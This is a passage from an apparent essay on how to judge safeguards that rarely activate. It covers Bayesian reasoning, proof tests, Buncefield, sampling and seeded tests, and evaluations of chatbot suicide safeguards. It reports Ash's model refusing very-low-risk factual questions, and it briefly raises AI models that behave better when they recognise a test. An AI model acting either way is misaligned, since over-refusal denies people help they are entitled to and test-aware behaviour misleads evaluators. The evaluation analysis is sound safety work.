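More often, people have only a rough idea of how many demands to expect. Suppose a safeguard is equally likely to be dead, meaning that it never acts, or to be working with a sensitivity of 80%. Suppose also that demands arrive at random and that two are expected over the period, so their number follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 2. The number of warranted activations by a working safeguard is then also Poisson, with a mean of $0.8 \times 2 = 1.6$. Ignoring false alarms, the chance that it stays silent is $e^{-1.6}$, or about 0.20. A dead safeguard is certain to stay silent. By Bayes' theorem,

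$$P(\text{works} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.20}{0.5 \times 0.20 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.17$$

So the probability that the safeguard works falls from 50% to about 17%, although a working safeguard would still have a one-in-five chance of recording no activations. The result depends heavily on the expected number of demands.

| Expected demands | Chance that a working safeguard stays silent | Probability that it works, given silence |
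|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 92% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 40% |
| 1 | 45% | 31% |
| 2 | 20% | 17% |
| 5 | 2% | 2% |

If demands come twice a year on average, 0.1 demands are expected in about 18 days and 5 in two and a half years, so 18 days without an activation give little reason to change one's mind.

When the expected number of demands is unknown, we have to average over the possibilities. Suppose the safeguard is equally likely to be in a quiet place, with 0.1 expected demands, or a busy one, with 10. A working safeguard then has about a 46% chance of never firing, nearly all of it from the quiet case, and the probability that the safeguard works falls only to 32%. Putting the average of about 5 demands into the formula would give 2%, which greatly overstates the evidence of failure. Someone who cannot put any range on the expected demand could defend almost any answer from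 0% to 50%.

People can also draw different conclusions from the same empty log. Consider two people who both start out thinking that the place is equally likely to be quiet or busy. The first gives the safeguard even odds of working, and the empty log makes that person 66% sure that the place is quiet. The second, a manager, starts out 95% sure that the safeguard works and ends up 90% sure of it, and 95% sure that the place is quiet. The manager has taken the empty log mainly as evidence that there is little danger. This is a correct use of Bayes' theorem, but the manager's confidence in the safeguard still comes almost entirely from prior belief.

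The example also simplifies by allowing only two kinds of safeguard. A safeguard with a threshold so high that its sensitivity is 5% has a 90% chance of never activating when two demands are expected, so a record with no activations is little help in telling it from one that doesn't work at all. The 17% is therefore not the probability that the safeguard has any function at all.

### Deterrence and earlier prevention

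A safeguard can also be silent because it has succeeded. A burglar who sees an alarm on a house may choose another house, so the alarm never activates. Suppose a working alarm deters 90% of burglars, so that two burglaries are expected if the alarm is broken but only 0.2 if it works. A working alarm then has an 85% chance of staying silent, and the probability that a silent alarm works is 46%, compared with 17% without deterrence. People who cite deterrence to defend a silent safeguard are right that its silence is weak evidence against it.

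But a lack of activations alone cannot make it more likely that a safeguard works either, because a dead safeguard never activates. This is true however strongly a working safeguard deters the events that would trigger it.

To credit a safeguard with deterrence, we need an independent measure of how often it was needed, such as reports from victims or a reviewed sample of cases in which it did not activate. Suppose the alarm's activation log is empty and the homeowner would find out about any burglary. If there were no burglaries, the probability that the alarm works rises to 86%. If there were two, it falls to about 0.2%.

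The 86% relies on knowing that about two burglaries would have happened without the alarm, which somebody might estimate from similar houses without alarms. It also assumes that only a working alarm deters burglars. If they cannot tell a working alarm from an empty box on the wall, both deter equally well, and a year without burglaries is not evidence that the electronics work. Deterrence is irrelevant when nobody chooses to cause the harm. A smoke alarm does not stop a pan of oil from overheating, and a program that monitors patients for sepsis does not deter the sepsis.

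Earlier prevention is a different explanation, because it reduces the need for the later safeguard whether or not that safeguard works. If developers train a chatbot to refuse nearly every dangerous request, a monitor that checks its answers will have little to catch, and the training deserves the credit for the harm avoided. The monitor may work well, but nobody has found out whether it does, and that will matter when someone gets past the training.

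### The limits of demonstrating very low failure rates

Even with a perfect record and a known number of demands, it takes a very large amount of evidence to prove that failures are extremely rare. A common requirement for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini consider this reasonable, since it still leaves a probability of about 0.1 that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft will have such a failure over 30 years. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the requirement is met would take 3 billion hours without a failure.

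Butler and Finelli worked through the same problem at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). If a control system fails on one ten-hour flight in a billion, a single copy running continuously would take over a million years, on average, to fail for the first time. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait for the first failure to 114 years.

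Butler and Finelli examined two ways around the problem. The first is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment with six programs, failures became rarer as programmers removed bugs. Butler and Finelli extended that trend for one program and calculated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

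The second is redundancy. Three teams write separate versions of the program, and the system follows the majority. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two or more versions will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence would produce. Programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases. Showing that coincident failures are rare enough would take as much testing as the original problem required.

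Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning. If an observer with no prior opinion sees a system run for $t$ hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will run for at least another $t$ hours before it fails. To conclude after only a thousand hours of testing that the system has an even chance of running for a million, the observer essentially has to believe this before testing starts. A developer's past successes support such a belief only weakly. For an observer with no prior opinion, five successes in five projects give a probability of 6/7, or 86%, that the next project will succeed.

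Despite these results, it can still be practical to test a safeguard that seldom has to act. Butler and Finelli noted an exception for systems that receive few inputs in service and run quickly in tests. A system that gets one input a month, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, would need about 16 days of testing instead of a million years. They considered this optimistic, because systems with infrequent inputs usually take longer to run and somebody has to judge whether each answer is correct. Still, many threshold safeguards are software that a company can run on thousands of cases overnight. The company could then support a claim of 1 miss in 1,000, provided that it can find 3,000 realistic demands.

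*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) describes two opposite lessons that engineers drew from the 1993 papers. Some concluded that nobody should attach probabilities to design faults, since asking for a number wastes money and encourages self-delusion. Others defended certifying systems without proof on the grounds that proof was infeasible. Littlewood and Strigini replied that choosing between certification methods requires some view of how often the systems that pass will fail, which is a question about probability. They also denied having set a universal limit. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests feasible, but the doubt was now whether the simulation was realistic and whether the program that checked the results was correct.

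Meanwhile, requirements had become stricter. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station had needed a probability of failure on demand of $10^{-7}$, and the system proposed for a newer reactor design needed $10^{-9}$. By the rule of three, demonstrating the stricter figure would take 3 billion demands without a failure. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international safety standard IEC 61508 also recognises the difficulty of demonstrating such levels by statistical testing. At a workshop in 2025, Strigini was still asking, in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, what regulators should make of expensive analyses that rate accidents as extremely improbable and are "so often wrong".

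Other researchers have tried to use prior knowledge without exaggerating it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends a candid prior, which includes all the available information, over a conservative one. But an engineer may be able to say only "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000". Conservative Bayesian inference, which *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies to autonomous vehicles, uses the least favourable prior consistent with that statement.

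This can be very strict, because the remaining 20% might all lie just above 1 in 1,000. In that case, no number of successful demands would raise the 80%, although they could soon establish a weaker claim such as 1 in 100. Incomplete records weaken the conclusion further. In an example from *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), uncertainty about which kinds of failure occurred can leave the guaranteed confidence at zero, however many correct classifications the software makes.

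### AI evaluations that record almost no events

Developers test whether an AI model is safe by giving it dangerous requests and having a program or a person score the answers. An answer counts as harmful if its score reaches a threshold, and many models give almost no harmful answers. Kaur applies the rule of three to these clean results. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a model that gives no harmful answer to any of them could still give one to as many as 1 in 174 similar prompts. A model would have a 59% chance of a clean result if its true rate were 1 in 1,000, and a 95% chance if it were 1 in 10,000.

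Clean results can still be informative. Suppose we think a model's rate of harmful answers is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. After 520 clean answers, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, it falls only to 44%. Kaur assumes these rates for illustration, and the calculations apply only to prompts like those in the test. In Kaur's comparison, the prompts in two such test sets were much more similar to each other than to ordinary users' messages, though they may be closer to real attackers' messages.

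Most evaluations also take only one or a few answers per prompt, although the same model can answer differently each time. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), 81.7% of prompt-model pairs had no failure in three attempts. By the exact formula, three answers without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63% for a given pair.

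Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested five fairly small models, taking 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its single most likely answer, and to 74% at least once over 10,000 random answers. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

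Some of these may be errors by the judging program. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one of 10,000 answers for 63% of the requests. But for most of the requests given to Olmo-3-7B, it flagged none of the 10,000 answers, so it cannot be making errors at that rate across all requests.

Rates this low matter because so many people use chatbots. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries to get the expected number of failures. At one failure in 100,000, ten million queries a day would produce about 100 failures a day. The result also depends on what the evaluators count as a failure. The paper's narrowest definition includes only harmful answers, while a broader one adds answers where the model should have refused. For Google's Gemma, those missing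 refusals made up 14% of answers.

Kaur points out that counting borderline answers raises the event rate, so a record with no events is more informative. But that record is mainly evidence about borderline answers, and a developer worried about instructions for a biological weapon still has to know how often the worst answers occur.

Angell and colleagues found a way to estimate the probability of harmful answers that are too rare to appear in a small ordinary sample. They altered a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to produce it, relative to the altered one. With 500 answers, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, whereas finding no harm in 500 ordinary answers would only give an upper bound of 0.6%. The method requires access to the model's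 internals, and the altered model has to produce the same kinds of harmful answer as the original.

A skilled attempt to provoke harm can also provide as much evidence as thousands of passive prompts. Suppose a team of testers gets harmful answers from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If the team fails with a new model that was equally likely to be dangerous or safe, the probability that it is dangerous falls to 10%. If the team also succeeds with 85% of safe models, the same failure lowers the probability only to 40%. To measure the success rate on dangerous models, developers have to try the procedure on a model they know to be dangerous. Kaur writes that developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often the procedure succeeds on them. If the new model can recognise a test and behave better during it, even a success rate measured this way will make the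 team's failure look more reassuring than it is.

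## How do you test a safeguard that rarely fires?

The owner of a safeguard that rarely fires can judge it without waiting years for enough emergencies, either by sending it artificial ones or by searching the cases it ignored for real emergencies it missed. These methods find different faults. For example, a safeguard can respond perfectly to every artificial emergency and still have a threshold that most real ones never reach.

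### Proof tests

A proof test checks whether a safeguard still works by sending it a signal that should make it act. Pressing the button on a smoke alarm is a simple example. Proof tests are meant to find dormant faults, which stay hidden until someone tests the safeguard or an emergency occurs.

Suppose that dormant faults occur at random, at a rate of $r$ a year, and that a test every $T$ years finds and fixes any fault. Just after a test, the safeguard works. After $t$ years, the chance that it has broken is $1-e^{-rt}$, which is close to $rt$ when $rt$ is small. Averaging over the interval gives the probability of failure on demand, for a demand that is equally likely to come at any time:

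$$\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T rt\,dt = \frac{rT}{2}$$

HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, takes this formula from the standard IEC 61508. If a safeguard develops 0.02 faults a year, or one every 50 years on average, the chance that it is broken when needed is 1% with yearly tests and 5% with tests every five years. If nobody ever tests it, the chance that it is broken is 33% after 20 years and 50% after 35.

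Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, describe the same quantity as the average share of a test interval that the safeguard spends out of order. They point out that it does not depend on how often the safeguard is needed. A safeguard needed once a century therefore requires as much testing as one needed every few years, if both are to be equally reliable when called on.

HSE restricts the formula, which assumes quick repairs, to safeguards that face no more than one demand a year and no more than two demands per test. Tests are meant to find faults before the safeguard is needed, so they should be much more frequent than demands.

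The test must also be able to find the fault. HSE gives an illustrative example of a valve that has to close in an emergency. Its dangerous faults occur at a combined rate of 0.016 a year, and the plant shuts down for a full test only every four years, so the probability of failure on demand is 3.2%. If operators also move the valve partway every three months while the plant is running, they can find faults that account for 0.009 of that yearly rate, and the probability falls to 1.5%. But even if they moved the valve every hour, the probability would not fall below 1.4%, because the other faults could still go undetected for up to four years, until the full test. Similarly, the test button on a smoke alarm mainly checks the battery, circuit and horn, and cannot show whether smoke from the kitchen would reach the sensor.

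Testers learn little about the threshold from a proof test, because they normally use a strong signal. A chatbot company could send its software an explicit suicide note every night and get an alert every time, even if the threshold were too high to detect most people in crisis.

### The switch at Buncefield

Sometimes a test disables the safeguard. This happened at Buncefield, an oil depot north of London, according to *Buncefield* (2011), a report on the explosion there by the British regulators, the COMAH Competent Authority.

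On the evening of 10 December 2005, a pipeline began delivering petrol into Tank 912. At 3:05 the next morning, the gauge that measured the tank's level stuck. The control room's screen showed a constant level while the tank kept filling, and the three alarms that depended on the gauge could not sound. A separate high-level switch should have closed the valves and sounded a final alarm, but it did nothing. Petrol began to overflow at 5:37, and a cloud of vapour exploded shortly after 6:00. More than 40 people were hurt, and the fire lasted five days.

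Technicians had tested the switch periodically. According to IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, the tests had indicated that it worked, although operating staff disagreed. A technician tested the switch by raising a lever, which set off the alarm circuit as a full tank would. The lever then had to return to horizontal, because any lower position disabled the switch. The manufacturer also sold the switch for detecting low levels, and lowering the lever was the test for that use. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever level, but the contractor who installed the switch left it off, apparently thinking it was there to prevent tampering. After each test, the lever either stayed in the disabled position or was free to fall into it.

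If each test has a probability $q$ of leaving the safeguard disabled until the next test, the average probability of failure on demand becomes roughly $q + rT/2$. More frequent tests reduce only the second term. With $r$ at 0.02 faults a year and $q$ at 10%, switching from yearly to monthly tests would lower the probability from 11% to about 10%. To find a safeguard that a test left disabled, somebody has to check it as staff normally leave it, before touching anything.

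The gauge had also stuck 14 times since the end of August, or about once a week. Whenever it stuck and the supervisors failed to notice, the switch was the only automatic protection against an overflow. That rate is far above HSE's limit of one demand a year. The operations manager did not know how often the gauge failed, because supervisors had not entered the failures in the defect log. Auditors had visited the depot, but the COMAH Competent Authority found that they had checked whether safety systems existed but not whether they worked.

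### Sampling below the threshold

To find out whether a working safeguard has its threshold in the right place, reviewers can read a random sample of the cases it did not flag. Suppose a company's software checks 1,000,000 conversations and flags 1,000, of which reviewers confirm 600 as true crises. They then read 5,000 of the 999,000 unflagged conversations, chosen at random, and find 4 more. The estimated number of missed crises is

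$$\frac{4}{5{,}000} \times 999{,}000 \approx 799$$

and the estimated sensitivity is 600 out of 1,399, or 43%.

Four is a small count, and another sample of the same size might easily have contained two crises or seven. A 95% confidence interval for a count of 4 runs from about 1.1 to 10.2, which corresponds to between 218 and 2,046 missed crises, or a sensitivity between 23% and 73%. That range is wide, but it is enough to reject a claim that the software catches 90% of crises. If the reviewers had found no crises, the upper limit by the rule of three would still have been about 600 missed crises, so the company could have claimed only that sensitivity was above 50%.

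To get a precise estimate, the reviewers would have to read 125,000 conversations to find about 100 missed crises, which would take over 4,000 hours at two minutes per conversation. They would also be reading the private conversations of people who had done nothing to attract attention.

Reviewers' errors matter a lot when crises are this rare. If they mistake 1 in 1,000 harmless conversations for a crisis, they will report about five false crises in a sample of 5,000, more than the number of true ones. A second reviewer can check each apparent crisis with little work. But nobody will recheck the thousands of conversations the first reviewer passed as harmless, and any crises among them make the safeguard look better than it is.

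Reading only the conversations just below the threshold, where missed crises are most common, gives a misleading estimate of how many crises the safeguard misses. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, a threshold of 3 catches 238 of 1,500 crises, a sensitivity of 16%. Between 2.5 and 3, there are about 225 crises among 5,080 conversations, or 4.4%, compared with only 0.13% among all unflagged conversations. Applying the 4.4% rate to every unflagged conversation would give an estimate of about 44,000 missed crises, when there are really 1,262. Counting only the 225 as missed would put sensitivity at 51% instead of 16%.

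A sample from just below the threshold, like the one U.S. Bank abandoned, can help decide only whether to lower the threshold a little. Here, lowering it to 2.5 would add about 23 reviews for each extra crisis caught. That may be well worth it, but the sample cannot show how many people are in crisis at much lower scores.

Reviewers can combine the two approaches by sampling separately from several ranges of scores and scaling up each result to the number of conversations in its range. They still need to read enough low-scoring conversations. Suppose they divide the unflagged conversations at a score of 1 and read 4,000 from the upper part and 1,000 from the lower. They will find about 26 crises, compared with about 6 in a simple random sample of 5,000. But the standard error of the estimated total only falls from 500 to about 490, because each crisis found in the lower sample counts as 840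 in the estimate. Reading 2,500 from each part reduces the standard error to about 380.

### Seeded tests and rare targets

A seeded test places a known dangerous case among ordinary ones. Many countries require airports to do this with a system called Threat Image Projection, which adds a picture of a gun or an explosive to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) explains that a screener who spots the threat learns immediately that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard have to retrain.

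Planting fake threats provides the test cases that an activation log lacks. If a screener finds 80 of 100 fake threats projected onto X-ray images, the 95% interval for the screener's detection rate on such threats is about 71% to 87%, even if no real weapon ever appears. This tests only the screener. An inspector who carries a dummy weapon through the checkpoint also tests the X-ray machine and the bag search.

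Screeners need testing partly because people tend to miss rare things. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects on a noisy background. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Later studies have found the same effect elsewhere. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of trials from a game in which players searched for illegal items. Players found 92% of items that appeared in more than 1% of trials, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study by Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe that also found the effect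 in experts. Specialists in reading mammograms missed 30% of cancers when researchers slipped the images into their normal clinical work, but only 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, offered a less worrying explanation. They found that people who rarely see a target habitually answer "nothing there" too quickly, and catch many of their mistakes when they can correct their last answer. This may explain some laboratory results, but it is less convincing for specialists who miss cancers in their ordinary work.

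Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers raised their own thresholds and became much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell targets from harmless items showed no reliable change. The average effect may be exaggerated, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects. It was also stronger when searchers learned after every trial whether they had been right, and people doing real searches seldom get that feedback. But the effect grew as the gap between the rare and common target rates widened, and real dangers are often much rarer than the 2% to 5% used in most of these experiments.

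Another recent study, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), attributes most misses of rare targets to wandering thoughts. Its 60 participants searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. If this explanation is right, shorter shifts might help more than reminders to be suspicious.

Seeded tests make targets more common, so they can improve the performance they are supposed to measure. In the first experiment by Becker and colleagues, 102 students searched for a letter T among misshapen Ls. A T appeared in 10% of the 250 ordinary trials. The students found more of these Ts when the researchers added 50 trials with known targets and feedback, with hardly any more false alarms. An airport that stops projecting threats should therefore expect its screeners to do worse than their last test results suggest.

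The benefit was mostly limited to targets that resembled the seeds. When students had to look for both a T and an O, extra trials with one letter mainly helped them find that letter. Eye tracking suggested that the seeds drew attention to similar shapes but did not make people search more items. An airport that projects mostly images of guns may therefore improve its screeners' detection of guns much more than their detection of explosives.

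Other results are mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier research in which only one of several remedies helped people find more of the rare targets. That remedy, inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback, also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

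A computer program's score for a conversation does not normally depend on how many harmless ones came before. But people usually review the conversations it flags, and alarm fatigue may lead them to dismiss real crises. A company can measure how often this happens by placing known crises among the conversations it sends to reviewers.

The main weakness of seeded tests is that people invent the seeds, which may not resemble real cases. Suppose a program catches 95% of explicit statements about suicide and 30% of hints. If nine in ten seeds are explicit but only four in ten real crises are, its measured sensitivity will be about 89%, while its true sensitivity is 56%. Reviewers can read unflagged conversations, estimate the real mixture from the crises they find, and use that estimate to design better seeds.

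### Silent trials and drills

A silent trial runs a safeguard on live cases and records its decisions without acting on them, as the hospitals near Boston did with the second version of Epic's sepsis program. Since the trial keeps every score, analysts can later work out what any threshold would have caught. When a safeguard is in use, a successful action can make a correct alert look like a false alarm, and a silent trial avoids this problem. For example, if a counsellor calls a user who is close to suicide after an alert and the user recovers, the records contain an alert and no suicide.

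A silent trial is harder to justify when the danger is immediate, because the software may identify somebody who is about to die and nobody will act on the alert. A company can reduce this risk by leaving its existing threshold in force and testing only the new one silently. It also needs a way to learn what happened to the people involved. A chatbot company rarely knows what a user did after closing the app, so it usually has to rely on reviewers' judgments of the conversation.

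Drills test the people and equipment needed after an alert. In the MERIT trial, staff often did not call the team. An announced drill shows whether staff are able to respond, and an unannounced one gives a better idea of whether they will respond in practice. At Buncefield, the control room's screen showed a red emergency stop button meant to close the tank valves, but nobody had ever connected it, and some supervisors did not know this. Pressing the button in a drill would have revealed the problem within minutes.

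### Comparing cases on either side of the threshold

A safeguard can detect danger and act promptly without helping anybody. Researchers can test whether it helps by comparing people whose scores were just above the threshold with people whose scores were just below it, a method called a regression discontinuity design. If the threshold is 3, somebody who scores 3.01 is probably much like somebody who scores 2.99, but only the first gets the intervention. This is fairer than comparing everyone who triggered the safeguard with everyone who did not, because the people who triggered it were in more danger to begin with.

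Suppose a company has a counsellor call every user who scores 3 or more. Of 2,000 users just below the threshold, 8% have another crisis within a month, compared with 6% of 2,000 users just above it. The difference of 2 percentage points has a 95% interval of about 0.4 to 3.6, so the calls probably help.

This conclusion holds only if nothing else changes at a score of 3. If a score of 3 also locks the user's account, the comparison cannot separate the two effects, and locked-out users may have their next crisis somewhere else. The comparison also fails if staff can raise the scores of people they are worried about to reach the threshold.

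Detecting an effect on a rare outcome takes a very large sample. If 1 in 1,000 of these users would die by suicide and the calls halved that risk, the company would need about 47,000 people on each side of the threshold to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A safeguard that hardly ever fires will never have that many, so the company would have to use a more common outcome, such as another crisis or contact with a helpline.

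The result applies only to people near the threshold, and people with the highest scores may benefit more or less than they do. But people near the threshold are the right group to study when deciding whether to lower it slightly. Sampling just below the threshold shows how many more people in crisis the company would reach, and this comparison shows how much the intervention would probably help them.

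### The Ash audit

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) searched 20,000 real conversations with Ash, Slingshot AI's mental-health chatbot, for people at risk whom its safeguards had missed. Ash has two safeguards against suicide and self-harm. The language model that writes its replies can recognise risk and give the user a crisis line's number. A separate classifier reads the user's messages and displays a banner with crisis resources if it detects risk.

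The researchers took 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December. They had another language model, the "judge", read each conversation four times and flag possible suicidal thoughts or self-harm. When the judge flagged a conversation that the classifier had not, two clinical psychologists read it, and a third settled any disagreement.

| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
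| Readings (out of 4) in which the judge had to flag a conversation | 1 | 3 |
| Conversations flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Of these, caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Sent to the psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Risk confirmed | 45 | 35 |
| No crisis resources given | 3 | 0 |

The classifier had therefore missed 80 confirmed cases. Its sensitivity among the cases the judge flagged was at most 85%, which assumes that all 456 conversations it caught were true cases. But in 77 of the 80 missed cases, Ash's replies included crisis resources. This is good evidence for having two safeguards that work differently. One user had set up a code of shapes and colours, in which red meant "about to do it", something few people designing a seeded test would have thought of. When the user later sent only the symbols, the classifier did not flag them, but the language model interpreted them correctly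 and gave crisis resources.

The three failures involved self-harm, not suicide. One user had typed only "SH", in the last message of the conversation. In another conversation, Ash persuaded the user to promise to contact someone but gave no helpline number. In the third, it talked the user out of self-harm without mentioning crisis resources, which the user had received a week earlier. Stamatis and colleagues call these edge cases, which seems fair for at least the first.

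The paper reports a failure rate of 0.38%, or 3 of the 800 conversations that the judge flagged. Nobody knew how many of the 20,000 conversations involved real risk, so the researchers used the judge's flags as a substitute. But the psychologists found no risk in 264 of the 800, and they never read the 456 that the classifier had caught. The same three failures can give very different rates depending on how many conversations are counted as risky.

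| Denominator | Conversations | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 20,000 | 0.015% |
| Flagged by the judge | 800 | 0.38% |
| Flagged, excluding those the psychologists judged free of risk | 536 | 0.56% |
| Confirmed by the psychologists | 80 | 3.75% |

The failure rate among the true cases that the judge flagged was between 0.56%, if all 456 unread conversations were true cases, and 3.75%, if none were. It is probably much closer to 0.56%, because two programs had independently flagged those conversations. The 0.015% figure reflects how rarely users mention self-harm more than how well Ash responds.

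None of these figures includes people at risk whom both the judge and the classifier missed. The psychologists read only conversations that the judge had flagged, so a conversation that it passed over counts as safe. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge this and call 0.38% a lower bound. Later in the paper, however, they give the failure rate for suicide risk as 0 out of 20,000, although psychologists had read only 344 of those conversations. (The paper gives the total as 343, but the two batches add up to 344.)

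A random sample of the 19,200 conversations that the judge did not flag would have helped estimate how many failures it missed. If the psychologists had read 1,000 of them and found no failures, there could still have been up to about 58 in total. If they had found one, the estimate would have been about 19 in total.

The number of cases that the classifier caught and the judge missed could give a rough estimate of how many both missed, without more reading. Suppose there were 100 of these, and that all 456 cases flagged by both programs were true. If the two programs missed cases independently, both would have missed about $80 \times 100 / 456$, or 18. Ash would probably have given crisis resources in most of those too. But the programs are likely to miss the same vague or indirect messages, which would make the number missed by both higher.

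The judge's instructions also leave out some people who may be at risk. Under them, the judge should not flag hopelessness alone, or urges to self-harm that the user is resisting and has ways to cope with. It should usually not flag someone who thinks about death but promises not to act and is engaging with the chatbot. These rules avoid many false alarms, but the same instructions warn that people in real danger may deny or play down their thoughts. The instructions also state at one point that the detection system had not flagged the conversation, which was untrue for at least 456 conversations and might have made the judge less likely to flag risk.

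The two months are hard to compare because the review rule changed. In September, a conversation the classifier had missed went to the psychologists if at least one of four readings flagged it. In December, at least three had to. The psychologists confirmed risk in 16% of the conversations they read from September and 51% of those from December, as we should expect with a higher threshold. All three failures came from September. Ash may have improved by December, but the stricter rule would also have missed borderline cases like the user who typed "SH". The 0.38% figure combines both months, so it mixes two definitions of a possible case.

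The audit did not measure false alarms, so a version of Ash that displayed a crisis banner in every conversation would have had no failures. Another part of the paper, in which the researchers gave Ash's language model 30 questions about suicide, shows signs of excessive caution. The model directly answered questions that clinicians had rated as very low risk, such as which American state has the highest suicide rate, only about 5% of the time. Three versions of GPT-5 always answered those questions. When asked for the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, Ash gave a direct answer only 25% of the time.

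Slingshot AI ran the study. Four of the six authors work there, including the corresponding author, and the other two are at Northwestern University and New York University. A developer is often the only organisation with access to its users' conversations, and these users had agreed to let researchers use theirs. But the company had an interest in a low failure rate, and its employees helped choose the denominator, the judge's instructions and the rule for sending conversations to psychologists. They published the full instructions and the count at each step, so outsiders can recalculate the rate.

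## Do chatbot safeguards activate when a user is at risk of suicide or violence?

ChatGPT, which has far more users than the mental-health chatbot Ash, also has two kinds of safeguard against suicide. OpenAI trains the model to answer suicidal statements with sympathy and a helpline number, and uses separate classifiers to block answers that break its safety rules.

### Thresholds for self-harm in ChatGPT

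In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI admitted that both safeguards can fail. Its classifiers had let through some content they should have blocked, usually because a classifier "underestimates the severity of what it's seeing". OpenAI said it was tuning the thresholds to correct this. The effects of training could also fade in long conversations. ChatGPT might point to a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that breaks the rules.

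Lowering a threshold makes sense if the classifier underestimates all crises by about the same amount. It will then catch as many crises as OpenAI intended, but with more false alarms. If the classifier underestimates only certain kinds of crisis, such as those that users express through hints or fiction, most of the extra conversations flagged at a lower threshold will be harmless. OpenAI did not say which of these two problems it had found, or how much it was changing the thresholds.

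On the day OpenAI published the post, Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company in California over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but that no safeguard ended the conversations or alerted his parents. OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 answer. It said that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had bypassed its protections, violating its terms of use. No court had yet tested either account.

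Both accounts could be true. If they are, the classifier detected the danger and ChatGPT repeatedly gave the response it was trained to give, but neither was enough. The 23 messages would have crossed almost any threshold, so lowering it would have made no difference. The system lacked a stronger action to take once they had crossed it. In August 2025 OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, and had not yet introduced alerts to parents, so even a very high score would not have alerted anyone outside the conversation.

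### The ChatGPT Health study

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a ChatGPT feature for medical questions. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues were testing whether it told people to get help urgently enough (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests. They then varied each of these 60 versions in 16 ways, by changing the patient's race and sex and by adding or leaving out a friend's opinion and an obstacle to getting care, which gave 960 conversations. Three doctors had rated the urgency of each case on a four-level scale, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now.

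Half of the vignettes had a single correct answer. In these, ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies (33 of 64 answers), telling the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It overestimated the urgency of 65% of the cases that patients could have monitored at home (83 of 128), mostly by suggesting an ordinary appointment. It did much better on intermediate cases that could wait for weeks, answering 93% correctly. Making all of its advice one level more urgent would therefore have corrected its advice for emergencies but worsened its advice for minor cases.

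The 52% under-triage rate comes from only two illnesses. ChatGPT Health under-triaged a severe asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood) in 5 of 32. In a separate test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, it sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 answers. Pooling all six emergencies would give an under-triage rate of 17%. In the asthma failures, ChatGPT Health's explanations mentioned an early sign that the patient's breathing was failing, but discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

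### A crisis banner that appeared unpredictably

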